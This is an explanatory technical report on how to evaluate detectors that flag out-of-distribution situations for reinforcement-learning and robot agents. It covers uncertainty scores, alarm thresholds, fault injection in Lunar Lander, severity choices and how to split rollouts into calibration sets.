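# Measuring how well a learned agent detects out-of-distribution situations

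## The agent, its uncertainty score and the alarm

Out-of-distribution detection means noticing, while a learned agent is operating, that its situation differs from those in its training. The agent might be a game-playing program that learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), a robot that learned by imitating people, or a language model that works through tasks with software tools. Such agents can do well in familiar conditions and then fail in unfamiliar ones with no outward sign of trouble. A detector runs beside the agent and computes a score that should rise when conditions change. A high enough score sets off an alarm, which can trigger a fallback, such as a self-driving car parking at the side of the road (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*).

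Many uncertainty scores seem as though they should rise when an agent meets an out-of-distribution situation. Testing whether a score does is harder for an agent than for an image classifier, and a small example shows why.

### A lander with a stuck engine

In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, a simulated craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to settle on a landing pad. At every time step the simulator outputs the craft's state as eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and a yes-or-no contact reading for each leg. The four possible actions are to do nothing or to fire the left, main or right engine.

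The policy is the rule that picks an action for each state, here a neural network. A transition consists of a state, the action the policy picks in it and the next state. A rollout, or episode, is one recorded run of the agent, with its states, actions and outcomes in order. A lander episode ends when the craft crashes, leaves the screen, comes to rest or runs out of time. The simulator's physics is the transition function, which determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and action. The states, actions, rewards and transition function together form a Markov decision process (MDP).

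In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a policy on this task until it averaged about 230 points a flight, where 200 counts as a solution, and then introduced faults mid-flight. One fault is a stuck actuator. From step 166 of a flight of up to 500 steps, the simulator replaces the policy's commands with a held engine action. At full severity, it does so until the flight ends. The action log still records the policy's commands, so it doesn't show the fault directly.

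The steps before 166 are in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same environment and policy as the data used to build the detector. The steps from 166 (the onset) onward are out-of-distribution (OOD) because one part of the system, the actuator, has changed since training.

Suppose the held action is "fire main engine". At step 166 the craft is descending normally and the policy commands "do nothing", but the engine fires anyway. At step 167 the craft is falling more slowly than it should. The policy picks an action for this slightly odd state, and again the engine fires regardless. Fifty steps later the craft may be tilted and high above the pad, in a state that no training flight reached.

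### Why an agent is not a classifier

Each action a policy takes changes the state that follows, so the policy helps produce its own later inputs. This differs from image classification, where the test pictures are supplied from outside and a wrong label on one doesn't affect the next.

Successive scores are therefore dependent. A craft that is tilted at step 200 is nearly always tilted at step 201, and a score that responds to tilt will be high at both. Three hundred scores from one flight provide much less evidence than three hundred scores from separate flights. Even separate flights are not fully independent if the same policy flew them all. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is a follow-up with fifteen detectors and six environments. It trained ten policies per environment and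 counted each policy, with its own rollouts and fitted detectors, as a single observation, because counting steps or episodes would have understated the uncertainty in the results.

A fault also affects the states that follow it. The state at step 300 reflects both the broken engine and 134 steps of the policy's responses to it. The benchmark therefore applies the stuck actuator in a live simulation, because changing the actions in the log of a healthy flight would leave the recorded states inconsistent with those actions. The fault's accumulated effects often make it easier to detect over time, but some steps remain hard. When the policy commands the same action that the actuator is stuck on, the engine does what the policy commanded, even though the step is OOD by definition.

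"Unfamiliar" also means something different for an agent than for a classifier. A picture of a truck is unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on animals because it fits none of the classifier's labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) point out that control problems have no such set of labels, because several different policies can be equally good in the same situation. They define OOD by what has changed in the MDP, especially in its transition function.

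### What the scores measure

Detectors differ mainly in which part of the rollout they use: the policy's output, the state, the whole transition, or a sequence of past scores. In this report, a higher score always means that a situation is more likely to be out-of-distribution, so we negate any signal that runs the other way.

Action entropy comes straight from the policy. Many policies assign a probability to each action and then draw one, and the entropy of that distribution is

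$$H(\pi(s_t)) = -\sum_i \pi(a_i \mid s_t)\,\log \pi(a_i \mid s_t).$$

Policy entropy is zero when one action has all the probability. With four equally likely actions, it is log 4, about 1.39. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* that training must lower entropy in the states an agent meets, so high entropy should mark states it has not met. The negative of the maximum action probability measures much the same thing. *DistAL* (2026) includes a counterpart for a robot policy with continuous actions, the standard deviation across 16 samples from the policy for the same input. None of these scores applies directly to the benchmark's lander policy, which estimates a value for each action instead of a probability.

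These signals take little compute, but they measure only the policy's indecision, and a policy can strongly prefer a wrong action. Sedlmeier and colleagues tested entropy in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They measured how well it separated familiar levels from new ones by AUROC (the probability that a random OOD score exceeds a random ID score, where 0.5 is chance). The eight fully trained policies scored between 0.52 and 0.76. Snapshots of the same policies after a single training update, when they had learned almost nothing, scored between 0.71 and 0.78. Entropy fell on familiar levels during training, as hypothesized, but it did not reliably stay high on new ones.

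In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in the same game on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin lay somewhere else. The agent could ask for help when its action distribution looked uncertain. It rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin, and mostly asked after it had made its mistake and reached the far wall.

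Ensemble disagreement needs a handful of extra networks. Each is trained on a different random resample of clean transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. The score is the spread of their predictions, which tends to grow where clean data are sparse. The calculation doesn't use the state that actually came next, which is a serious weakness for the lander. When the engine first sticks, the state and the command are both familiar, so the networks make similar predictions and the score stays low while the craft goes the wrong way. The score can rise later, once the craft has strayed.

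Prediction error fills that gap. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) of Haider and colleagues also learns to predict the next state, but it then compares prediction with outcome. Their version draws 200 predictions from each of five networks and computes the squared error of each against the observed next state. How to combine the thousand errors is a design choice that affects sensitivity. The lander benchmark takes the smallest:

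$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\bigl\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

where $m$ runs over networks and $k$ over draws. The score is high only if not one of the draws came close. A stuck engine should raise it at the first step where command and action differ. There are blind spots. An agent can wander into unfamiliar territory where each single transition remains easy to predict. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that disturbances correlated over time may slip through too, if they barely alter any one transition. And a large error is ambiguous, since some perfectly normal moments, such as a leg touching the ground, may be hard to predict.

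Mahalanobis distance and density estimates ignore actions altogether in their simplest form. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state $x_t$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of the clean states, in units that account for how the eight numbers normally vary together:

$$z_t = (x_t-\mu)^{\mathsf T}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(x_t-\mu),$$

with $\Sigma$ the covariance of the clean states and $\lambda I$ a small term that keeps the inversion stable. This assumes a roughly elliptical cloud of clean states. A kernel density estimate drops that assumption and scores each state by the negative logarithm of its estimated density, at the price of working badly when the state has many dimensions. Both catch states in the wrong place. Both miss a sensor that lags by a few steps, because every late reading is a perfectly normal state.

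In the lander benchmark, the density estimate detected a stuck engine better than the other seven detectors, with an AUROC of 0.919 against clean scores from the same time steps, even though it does not take the action as input. It detected the fault through its effect on the craft's position, and its first alarm came 45 steps after onset on average. Whether that is soon enough depends on how long the craft has before it hits something.

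Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) learns its own measure of distance. In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) train a network $\phi$ to map normal inputs close to a fixed point $c$, and score a new input by $\lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2$. This suits images, where distances between raw pixels mean little. A careless choice of centre or architecture can let the network map every input onto $c$, making every score zero, which the paper calls "hypersphere collapse". The choice of input also matters. Trinh and colleagues fed Deep SVDD the internal features of their CoinRun agent and found no link between the misplaced coin and the requests for help. Their explanation is that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all, in which case no distance computed from those features could show that it was misplaced.

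Cumulative sums (CUSUM) add memory to some other per-step statistic $e_t$, such as a prediction error. With $\nu$ the statistic's normal mean and $k$ a small allowance,

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

If $e_t$ runs 0.3 above its mean and the allowance is 0.1, the sum grows by 0.2 a step and reaches 5 after 25 steps, even though no single step looks alarming. After a brief glitch, the sum falls back. Nasvytis and colleagues favour accumulation on theoretical grounds, because a rule that looks at one score at a time ignores earlier scores. They report that adding it to their own time-series detector, DEXTER, cut the time to detection. The fifteen-detector follow-up found the opposite, with detection taking 132 steps on average with accumulation and 46 without. The theory may still be sound, since the threshold has to suit the sum and the choice of threshold probably explains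 part of the difference. The follow-up set the accumulating version's threshold from the highest value in each clean episode, which is a stricter rule than the one it used for plain DEXTER.

### From score to alarm

An operator cannot tell from a raw score alone whether to worry, and scores such as an entropy of 0.9 and a squared distance of 40 are on unrelated scales. The detector therefore compares the score with a threshold $h$ and raises an alarm at step $t$ if $S_t \ge h$. The threshold is usually a high percentile, such as the 95th, of the scores on clean rollouts.

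Once the threshold is set, every test step falls into one of four categories. The counts below are invented for illustration and cover 1,000 steps from clean flights and 1,000 from flights after the engine has stuck.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID steps | 50 (false alarms) | 950 (correct silences) | 1,000 |
| OOD steps | 620 (detections) | 380 (misses) | 1,000 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of ID steps that raise an alarm, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of OOD steps that raise an alarm, here 620 out of 1,000, or 62%. Much of the literature, including Sedlmeier and colleagues, treats OOD as the positive class and calls these the "false-positive rate" and "true-positive rate". A detection rate can only be interpreted alongside the false-alarm rate, because a detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would score 5% on both.

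Setting the threshold from clean scores largely determines the upper row of the table but not the lower row. A worse detector with a threshold set by the same rule will still have about 50 and 950 in the upper row, but might have 60 and 940 in the lower. In the follow-up study, fourteen of the fifteen detectors raised alarms on between 4.7% and 5.1% of clean steps, as expected with a 95th-percentile threshold, but their average delay from onset to first alarm ranged from 11 steps to 225.

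The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per episode. At 5% per step, a clean flight of 500 steps produces 25 false alarms on average. If a single alarm makes the whole episode count as a false alarm, the per-episode rate could be close to 100% at the same threshold. The per-episode rate can't be calculated from the per-step rate, because dependent scores make alarms cluster, so it has to be measured by counting the clean episodes that contain an alarm.

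To fill in the table honestly, an evaluator has to follow a set order. The evaluator first chooses the OOD test cases and states exactly what changes in each and when. The next step is to divide the reference set, which contains all the ID rollouts, into separate parts for fitting the detector, setting the threshold and testing on clean data. The evaluator then sets the threshold using only the clean scores. After that, the evaluator measures how well the ID and OOD scores separate, using AUROC and FPR95 (the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD units), and checks that the change itself causes the separation, rather than something else, such as scores drifting upward late in every flight. The evaluator then measures how many OOD cases the alarms catch at the chosen threshold, how soon they catch them, and how often they are false. Finally, the evaluator tests whether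 an agent that can stop or call for help on an alarm does better than one that can't.

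## Choosing the out-of-distribution test cases

To count detections and misses, an evaluator must first decide which steps should raise an alarm. For the stuck engine, Mittag and colleagues chose every step after the fault began, including those on which the engine happened to do what the policy commanded. Some other studies count only changes to the physics, and one counts only changes that make the agent fail. The same detector can score near chance on one set of test cases and rank first on another.

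### What has to change

An agent receives an observation and picks an action, then the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. A change to any part of this loop could count as out-of-distribution.

Nasvytis and colleagues divide out-of-distribution situations into sensory and semantic anomalies. A sensory anomaly, such as a smudge on a camera lens, changes the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics. It can also hide part of the state, which turns the MDP into a partially observable one. A semantic anomaly, such as a change in gravity, alters the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The names come from work on classifiers, where a sensory shift affects the inputs and a semantic shift affects the labels. For an agent, the transition function takes the place of the labels.

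Earlier papers used other terms. Danesh and Fern (2021) wrote of "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" anomalies, while Haider and colleagues used OOD only for severe changes to the MDP itself, which left no term for sensor problems such as a noisy camera. Nasvytis and colleagues object that a self-driving car in a hailstorm faces sensor and dynamics problems at once, because ice obscures its cameras and makes the road slippery. A good detector should catch either kind of problem.

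In *Guaranteeing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant and colleagues (2025) define OOD for single transitions. As Mittag and colleagues summarise it, the definition is based on a shift in transition probability. A step is therefore OOD if the lander's policy commands "do nothing" and the stuck main engine fires. If the policy commands the main engine, the next state is as likely as it would be with a working engine, so the step is in-distribution despite the fault. This is tidier than labelling every step after the fault begins as OOD. But a step in a part of the sky the lander never visited in training also counts as in-distribution if the physics there is normal, however badly the policy flies there.

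A changed task fits neither class. For example, the reward might now favour hovering instead of landing, while the observations and physics stay the same. When Mittag and colleagues changed only the reward in their fifteen-detector follow-up, every detector's scores stayed identical, because none of the detectors takes the reward as input. A version of CUSUM that did take it as input reached an AUROC of 0.96 at the highest severity. An evaluator who includes a changed task therefore has to check that the change affects at least one of the detector's inputs, as CoinRun's misplaced coin did by appearing on the screen.

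The follow-up uses the broadest definition of OOD, which covers any change from the training setup in any part of the loop. This definition works as long as the study states which part changed, when, and by how much.

### Labelling by shift or by failure

All the definitions so far use shift labels, which classify a case by what changed. Failure labels instead count a case as positive only if the policy fails. If the lander's engine runs slightly strong and the craft still lands safely, a detector that raises no alarm has missed an OOD case under shift labels but is correct under failure labels. A crash in ordinary conditions is a positive case under failure labels and a negative one under shift labels.

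The choice of labels can change the results substantially. In an invented example, 100 flights have a fault and 60 of them crash. The detector raises an alarm on 54 of the crashes and on 8 of the 40 safe landings. The detection rate is 62% under shift labels but 90% under failure labels, because the 32 safe landings without an alarm no longer count as misses. The 8 alarms on safe landings now count as false alarms.

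There are good reasons to label by shift:

- The evaluator caused the change and so knows exactly when it began. Failure has no such clear starting point, since a crash at step 400 may have been unavoidable from step 250.
- Shift labels don't depend on the policy. If someone trains a sturdier policy, the same fault may stop causing crashes, and under failure labels the detector's results would change even though the detector had not.
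- A detector built only from clean data has information about what is familiar and none about what is dangerous. Shift labels test it on the job it can do.

The argument for failure labels is that operators mostly care about failures. According to the follow-up, false alarms cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to disregard alerts, and an alarm about a harmless change has much the same effect. Some changes even help the agent. When Nasvytis and colleagues added noise to the underlying state in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, the agent's reward tended to rise. They dropped this test case because they had defined their noise levels by how much reward the agent lost. If they had kept it, a detector scored against shift labels would have scored worse for not flagging noise that helped the agent.

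Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two rules, using failure to choose the test environments and the shift to label the observations. They trained a policy, ran it in many altered versions of its environment and kept the versions in which it failed. The detectors then had to separate observations in those versions from ordinary ones. Keeping only these versions guarantees that every OOD case matters, but the results can't show how often a detector would raise an alarm over harmless novelty.

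Shift labels seem the better default for testing whether a score responds to unfamiliar situations, while failure labels are closer to what an operator needs when deciding whether to install an alarm. An evaluator can get most of the benefit of both by labelling cases by shift, recording how each faulty rollout ended, and reporting separate detection rates for failed and successful rollouts. This requires rollouts in which the fault could affect the outcome, which many test cases don't provide.

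### Editing a recording or breaking the simulation

An evaluator can make a test case in two ways. Post-hoc injection alters the observations in a recorded clean rollout from the fault's onset onward. Live injection applies the fault while the agent is acting, so the policy responds to the consequences.

Post-hoc injection takes little compute and is well controlled. Each corrupted rollout is identical to a clean one except for the corruption, so no difference between them can come from the policy reacting differently. But the policy never receives the corrupted readings. If an evaluator adds noise to a recording of a smooth landing, the recorded craft still lands smoothly, whereas a real craft with a noisy altitude sensor might fire its engine at the wrong moment. A post-hoc case therefore tests whether the detector flags bad data but leaves out the trouble that data would cause. It also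 has no outcome of its own to label, because the flight ends exactly as the clean one did. Nasvytis and colleagues avoid these problems by adding sensor noise before the observation reaches the agent.

Actuator and dynamics faults need the live method. As the stuck-engine example showed, actions edited to simulate an actuator fault no longer match the recorded states. Editing the states to simulate a dynamics fault creates a similar mismatch, because the recorded actions were chosen for the original states. Suppose the craft normally drops 0.02 units per step and a fault multiplies every change of state by 2.2, so that it drops 0.044. After ten steps it is 0.24 units lower than it would have been. In a live run, the policy receives the lower altitude as input and may fire the main engine. An edited log pairs the lower altitude with actions chosen for the higher one, so the policy appears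 not to respond to the approaching ground, which no real fault of this kind would produce.

Live injection requires access to the simulator's internals and a separate clean flight with the same random seed for comparison. The two flights diverge after the fault begins, so a difference in scores reflects both the fault and its later effects. The injected fault may also only roughly approximate a real one. In the follow-up, for example, dynamics faults act on the full physical state in the simulated walking robots but only on the observations in Breakout, a simplified video game.

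### The nine faults of OOD-RL-Bench

The lander benchmark applies five of its faults post hoc and four live. Each fault has a severity $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. The last column gives the AUROC of the best of the eight detectors, averaged over 20 flights and measured against clean scores from the same time steps.

| Fault | Method | What changes after onset | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian state noise | Post hoc | Random noise on every state value | 0.999 |
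| State feature dropout | Post hoc | Each value falls to zero with probability $0.8\sigma$ | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | Post hoc | Some values swap places in time, so they no longer fit the others | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | Post hoc | Values jump by $2\sigma$ standard deviations and spread out | 0.997 |
| Observation delay | Post hoc | Each reading is up to ten steps old | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | Live | A held engine action replaces the command with probability $\sigma$ | 0.919 |
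| Dynamics scaling | Live | Every change of state grows by a factor of $1+1.5\sigma$ | 0.927 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Live | The same growth, but only when the policy commands the main engine | 0.636 |
| Gradual drift | Live | The growth factor climbs from 1 to $1+1.5\sigma$ over 200 steps | 0.869 |

The four faults at the top are close to solved, so they are useful for checking that a detector works at all but barely separate good detectors from each other.

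Observation delay is hard to detect because each late reading is itself a normal state. In the follow-up, Mahalanobis distance and the density estimate scored 0.504 and 0.509 on delayed lander readings, which is about chance. The delay can be detected only from a mismatch between a reading and the data logged around it. The log pairs a late state with the current command, so the next logged movement reflects an older command. PEDM predicts the movement from the current command, so it can detect the delay when the two commands differ. During a long steady descent they are often the same, which leaves no mismatch to detect. PEDM reached 0.733 on the lander in the follow-up but only 0.540 on Breakout.

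Action-conditioned dynamics is hard to detect partly because the benchmark labels every step after onset as OOD, even though the fault acts only when the policy commands the main engine. On the other steps the physics is normal, so a detector that examines transitions has little to detect except the displacement left by earlier steps. If OOD were defined by transition probability, many of the steps now counted as misses would be true negatives.

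The value of 0.919 for the stuck actuator reflects how the fault affected the flight, and Mittag and colleagues caution against reading it as a diagnosis of the actuator.

### How severe to make the fault

A detector's result on a fault depends heavily on how large the fault is. Mittag and colleagues demonstrated this by running PEDM on dynamics scaling at five severities:

| Severity | Growth factor | AUROC |
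|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 |

The table of nine faults lists 0.927 for dynamics scaling, which matches the result at severity 0.8. Someone who reported only the result at severity 0.1 would conclude that PEDM barely works on this fault. An evaluator who can see detector results while choosing severities can make PEDM look strong or weak, perhaps without intending to.

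Severity settings don't carry over between environments either. A setting of 0.4 might barely affect a lander but severely disrupt a simulated humanoid, and a higher setting does not always have a larger effect. In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues therefore chose the severities before running any detector. They ran a pilot policy from twenty starting seeds over a range of settings and measured how much each fault changed the data, for example by the distance between the faulty and clean states. They then fitted a curve that could only rise with severity and used it to pick five severities, whose effects were roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect the fault could have in that environment.

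Nine faults in six environments make 54 pairs, of which 39 qualified. Of the 15 that failed, six became numerically unstable at high severity, four had effects that shrank as severity rose, and three had too few distinct levels. The other two involved action-conditioned dynamics, where the triggering action was too rare or too common. Only four faults qualified in every environment: Gaussian noise, feature dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator. Mittag and colleagues originally required at least six usable faults per environment but lowered the minimum to four after seeing these results. They did so before testing any detector, so the change could not have favoured one.

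The procedure removes one bias but makes the test easier. Three of the four remaining faults are ones that the best detectors had almost solved on the lander. The procedure dropped the two hardest faults, observation delay and action-conditioned dynamics, in four of the six environments each. The follow-up's main averages therefore describe performance on faults that are easy to control, which here are mostly also easy to detect. The five levels are also only ranks, so the second level of noise and the second level of a stuck actuator may not be equally bad. A level set with the pilot policy may also affect another policy differently.

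Even with that limitation, testing several levels revealed differences between the detectors that testing only strong faults would have mostly missed. At the weakest level, ACTI, the detector that the follow-up proposes, reached an AUROC of 0.923, against 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER. (ACTI compares how likely each transition is forwards and backwards, then averages the result over 20 steps.) At the strongest levels, the gaps shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02.

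### How the choice of cases changes the ranking

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro built their 2021 benchmark because earlier researchers had made their own test environments. They altered the physics of Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and of Pendulum. In Cartpole, they set quantities such as gravity or pole length to between a tenth and ten times their normal values. In the video game Pong, they corrupted the images with noise, blur or coarse pixels. Their main tables give each detector's best result over several training runs, which overstates its typical performance. When the pole in Cartpole was four times its usual length, an ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, but its average over five runs was 0.883.

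In the same year, Danesh and Fern added several kinds of observation noise to seven classic environments. In 2023, Haider and colleagues changed the dynamics of four environments, including two robot arms, and PEDM performed best in nearly all of them. These benchmarks established the practice of changing one known thing at a time, but they are now mainly of historical interest. Nasvytis and colleagues objected that the disturbances were either constant, like a new value for gravity, or independent from one step to the next. Errors can also be correlated over time, as when dust on a lens affects successive readings in a similar way.

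To imitate this, Nasvytis and colleagues generated noise in which each value depends on an earlier one:

$$Y_t = \phi\,Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ sets how strongly the last value carries over. In a variant, each value depends on the one two steps back. They trained each agent with ordinary uncorrelated noise already present. At a random step in each test episode the noise became correlated, while its magnitude stayed the same. A detector could not succeed just by noticing that noise had appeared. It had to notice that the pattern had changed.

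PEDM mostly failed. Its average AUROC was 0.51 when the observation consisted only of noise, 0.59 when noise affected the agent's observations, and 0.57 when it affected the underlying state. The exception was Reacher, a simulated robot arm, where PEDM averaged 0.84 on observation noise with one-step correlation. Without those three Reacher results, the average for observation noise falls from 0.59 to 0.54. DEXTER, which computes statistics over the last ten states and checks how unusual they are, had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 settings. But it was not always reliable, and its AUROC on Reacher with noise in the underlying state ranged from 0.51 to 0.70.

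To get these numbers, Nasvytis and colleagues took the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, reasoning that unusually low scores can also signal a change. No result can then fall below 0.5, and a detector with no information will average slightly above it, so PEDM's results may be slightly closer to chance than they look.

On OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM came first of eight detectors with an average AUROC of 0.874, ahead of a detector based on time-series features at 0.839. Much of the difference comes from the test cases. None of the nine faults is time-correlated noise, and three of them (dynamics scaling, action-conditioned dynamics and gradual drift) are versions of one operation that directly disturbs the transitions PEDM predicts. PEDM led on all three. Since the average gives each fault equal weight, adding or removing a variant can change the ranking.

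The ranking also changed on the lander itself, where the follow-up reported AUROCs of 0.913 for time-series features, 0.907 for DEXTER and 0.885 for PEDM on the four faults common to all environments. The follow-up used ten newly trained policies and different severities, so the choice of faults may not explain the whole reversal.

Severity alone can also reverse the ranking of detectors. Nasvytis and colleagues also tested five of the older kinds of fault in Cartpole and Reacher, each in a minor and a severe form. DEXTER had the higher AUROC in nine of the ten minor cases, and PEDM in nine of the ten severe ones. For the Cartpole fault that scaled the agent's actions, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.94 as the fault grew, while DEXTER's fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the pattern to DEXTER's need for a window of several steps and suggest using the two detectors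 together.

A single average is therefore a poor guide to which detector to install. It is better to start from the faults the agent might meet, include slow and time-correlated ones, and report results for each fault at several severities. Public test suites add the risk that developers can tune new detectors to the faults in them. Mittag and colleagues recommend holding back whole families of faults during development.

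## Collecting the in-distribution reference set

The reference set defines which situations count as familiar, and the alarm threshold is a percentile of the scores from that set. If those scores are lower than the agent's ordinary scores, the alarm will go off too often, and if they are higher, it will miss faults it could have caught. Neither error is visible from the threshold alone.

### Freezing the policy and dividing the rollouts

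The evaluator first freezes the policy's weights, then runs the policy under training conditions and records the rollouts. Logs from training are unsuitable because a reinforcement-learning agent changes throughout training and takes many random actions to explore, so most of the logs come from earlier, less skilled versions of the policy. A threshold computed from them would allow for crashes that the finished lander no longer has.

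In the fifteen-detector follow-up, Mittag and colleagues froze all ten policies per environment before fitting any detector, and neither picked nor replaced a policy because of its performance. Each policy supplied 90 clean rollouts, which they divided into four sets:

| Set | Rollouts | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 30 | Train the detector on clean behaviour |
| Profile | 20 | Estimate the normal score at each time step |
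| Threshold | 20 | Compute the 95th percentile |
| Clean test | 20 | Measure false alarms and compare with faulty rollouts |

Many detectors have no use for a profile set. The follow-up's own detector, ACTI, needs one because normal scores change in the course of an episode. It turns a raw score $i_t$ into

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\max(\sigma(t),\,\epsilon)},$$

where $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of clean scores at step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Using a separate mean and spread for each step, instead of one pair for the whole episode, raised AUROC by 0.009 and brought the first alarm forward by 16 steps on average, in a test at the middle severity. Twenty rollouts are not many for this job, since each contributes only one value per step. For roughly normal scores, a standard deviation estimated from 20 values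 has a standard error of about 16%.

The evaluator should assign whole rollouts, not single steps, to the sets. If someone shuffles the steps from all the flights and splits them at random, step 200 of a flight may land in the fitting set and step 201 in the threshold set. Neighbouring steps are so alike that the detector has in effect trained on its threshold data. The problem is worse for scores computed over a window, because two 20-step windows that start one step apart share 19 steps.

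Each set also needs its own random seeds, as in the follow-up. The seed fixes the random push at the start of a lander flight, so a policy that always picks the same action in the same state would repeat the flight exactly if the seed were reused. Preprocessing can also leak information between sets, for instance if the evaluator rescales the states using an average over all 90 rollouts. For Breakout, Mittag and colleagues had to compress about 1,600 binary pixels into 128 numbers. They used a random projection fixed before they collected any data, so it could not carry information between sets.

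### Why the threshold needs fresh rollouts

The division keeps the rollouts that trained the detector out of the threshold calculation. Training makes the error small on those rollouts in particular, because a prediction network partly learns accidental details of its training data that new rollouts don't share.

Linear regression shows the size of the effect. With $p$ fitted parameters, $n$ data points and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error is about $\sigma^2(1 - p/n)$ on the fitted data and $\sigma^2(1 + p/n)$ on new outcomes at the same inputs. With one parameter for every five data points, these averages are $0.8\sigma^2$ and $1.2\sigma^2$. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate on the fitted data will give a rate of about 11% on the new outcomes.

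Neural networks don't follow this formula, but they have enough parameters to overfit. PEDM had at least 96,760 parameters in every environment of the follow-up, while 30 lander flights of up to 500 steps supply at most 15,000 transitions. The problem is simplest to see in a kernel density estimate, where every state used for fitting is at distance zero from itself and so raises its own estimated density.

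The rollouts used to build the profile can't be reused to set the threshold either. In a set of 20 values, no value can lie more than about 4.25 sample standard deviations from the set's mean, however extreme it is, because an outlier also inflates the standard deviation. The profile rollouts' standardised scores are therefore capped in a way that scores from a new flight are not.

With separate sets, the follow-up's false-alarm rates were close to the intended 5%, but that result applies only to the same frozen policies under the same conditions. Collecting rollouts that resemble what the agent will do in deployment is harder.

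### Whose rollouts to use

If a robot learned by imitation, an evaluator could compute the threshold from the human demonstrations its policy was trained on. This seems like a shortcut because the demonstrations already exist and show the task done properly, and using them would save days of robot time.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, calibrated on the trained policy's own successful rollouts instead. They worked with diffusion policies, which generate a plan of several future actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The robot carries out the first few actions and then plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. Their detector, STAC, samples many plans at each planning step and measures how far the distribution of the new plans has moved from that of the old ones over the stretch they share. It adds these distances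 up as the rollout goes on:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\bigl(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\bigr),$$

where $j$ is the number of replans so far, $k$ is the number of actions executed between plans, and $\bar\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the older and newer distributions over the shared actions. A robot that wavers between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right runs up a large total.

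Each calibration rollout contributes one number, its final total. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these totals, using 50 rollouts per simulated task and 10 for a real robot pushing a chair. They also prove that if a new rollout comes from the same distribution as the successful calibration rollouts, the chance of any alarm during it is at most $\delta$, here 5%. The bound does not apply to rollouts from another distribution, such as human demonstrations.

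Setting the STAC threshold from demonstrations should make it too low, because the policy was trained on those states. When the evaluator feeds the policy a recorded demonstration, it sees only states the human reached, so its successive plans should agree well. When the robot acts on its own, small errors take it off the demonstrated path and compound as it replans. The rollout may still succeed, but its plans have shifted more along the way. The score is also summed over time, so if the robot takes 14 seconds on a task the human did in 10, its total will tend to be higher for that reason alone.

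As an invented example, suppose the totals on demonstrations average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, those on the policy's own successes average 12 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and both are normally distributed. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the demonstration totals would be 13.3, and about 30% of the policy's successful rollouts would exceed it, instead of the intended 5%. The 95th percentile of the policy's own successes would give a threshold of 16.1.

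With other scores, a threshold set from demonstrations could instead be too high, causing the detector to miss faults. This might happen if several people demonstrate a task in different styles, some of which the policy never uses, and the detector scores states by their distance from the average demonstration. Demonstrations can still be used to fit the detector, but the threshold should come from the frozen policy acting on its own. Rollouts in which a supervisor took over partway through should therefore be excluded too.

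### Keeping only the successes

Agia and colleagues discarded failed rollouts before calibrating. In familiar conditions, their policy for closing a box with two mobile robots succeeded 91% of the time. If the evaluator kept the 9% that failed and they had the highest totals, the 95th percentile would fall among the failures, and the detector would miss some failures of the kind it is meant to catch. Discarding them avoids this, and the evaluator does not have to collect failures deliberately. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) lists not needing failure data as an advantage of this kind of monitoring.

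Filtering raises the false-alarm rate under shift labels, because an alarm during a failure in familiar conditions then counts as a false alarm. In familiar conditions on the box-closing task, the most accurate version of STAC raised an alarm on every failure and on 6% of successes, or about 14% of all rollouts. The threshold's nominal rate was 5%. Under failure labels, the same detector has a false-alarm rate of 6%, close to the nominal 5%.

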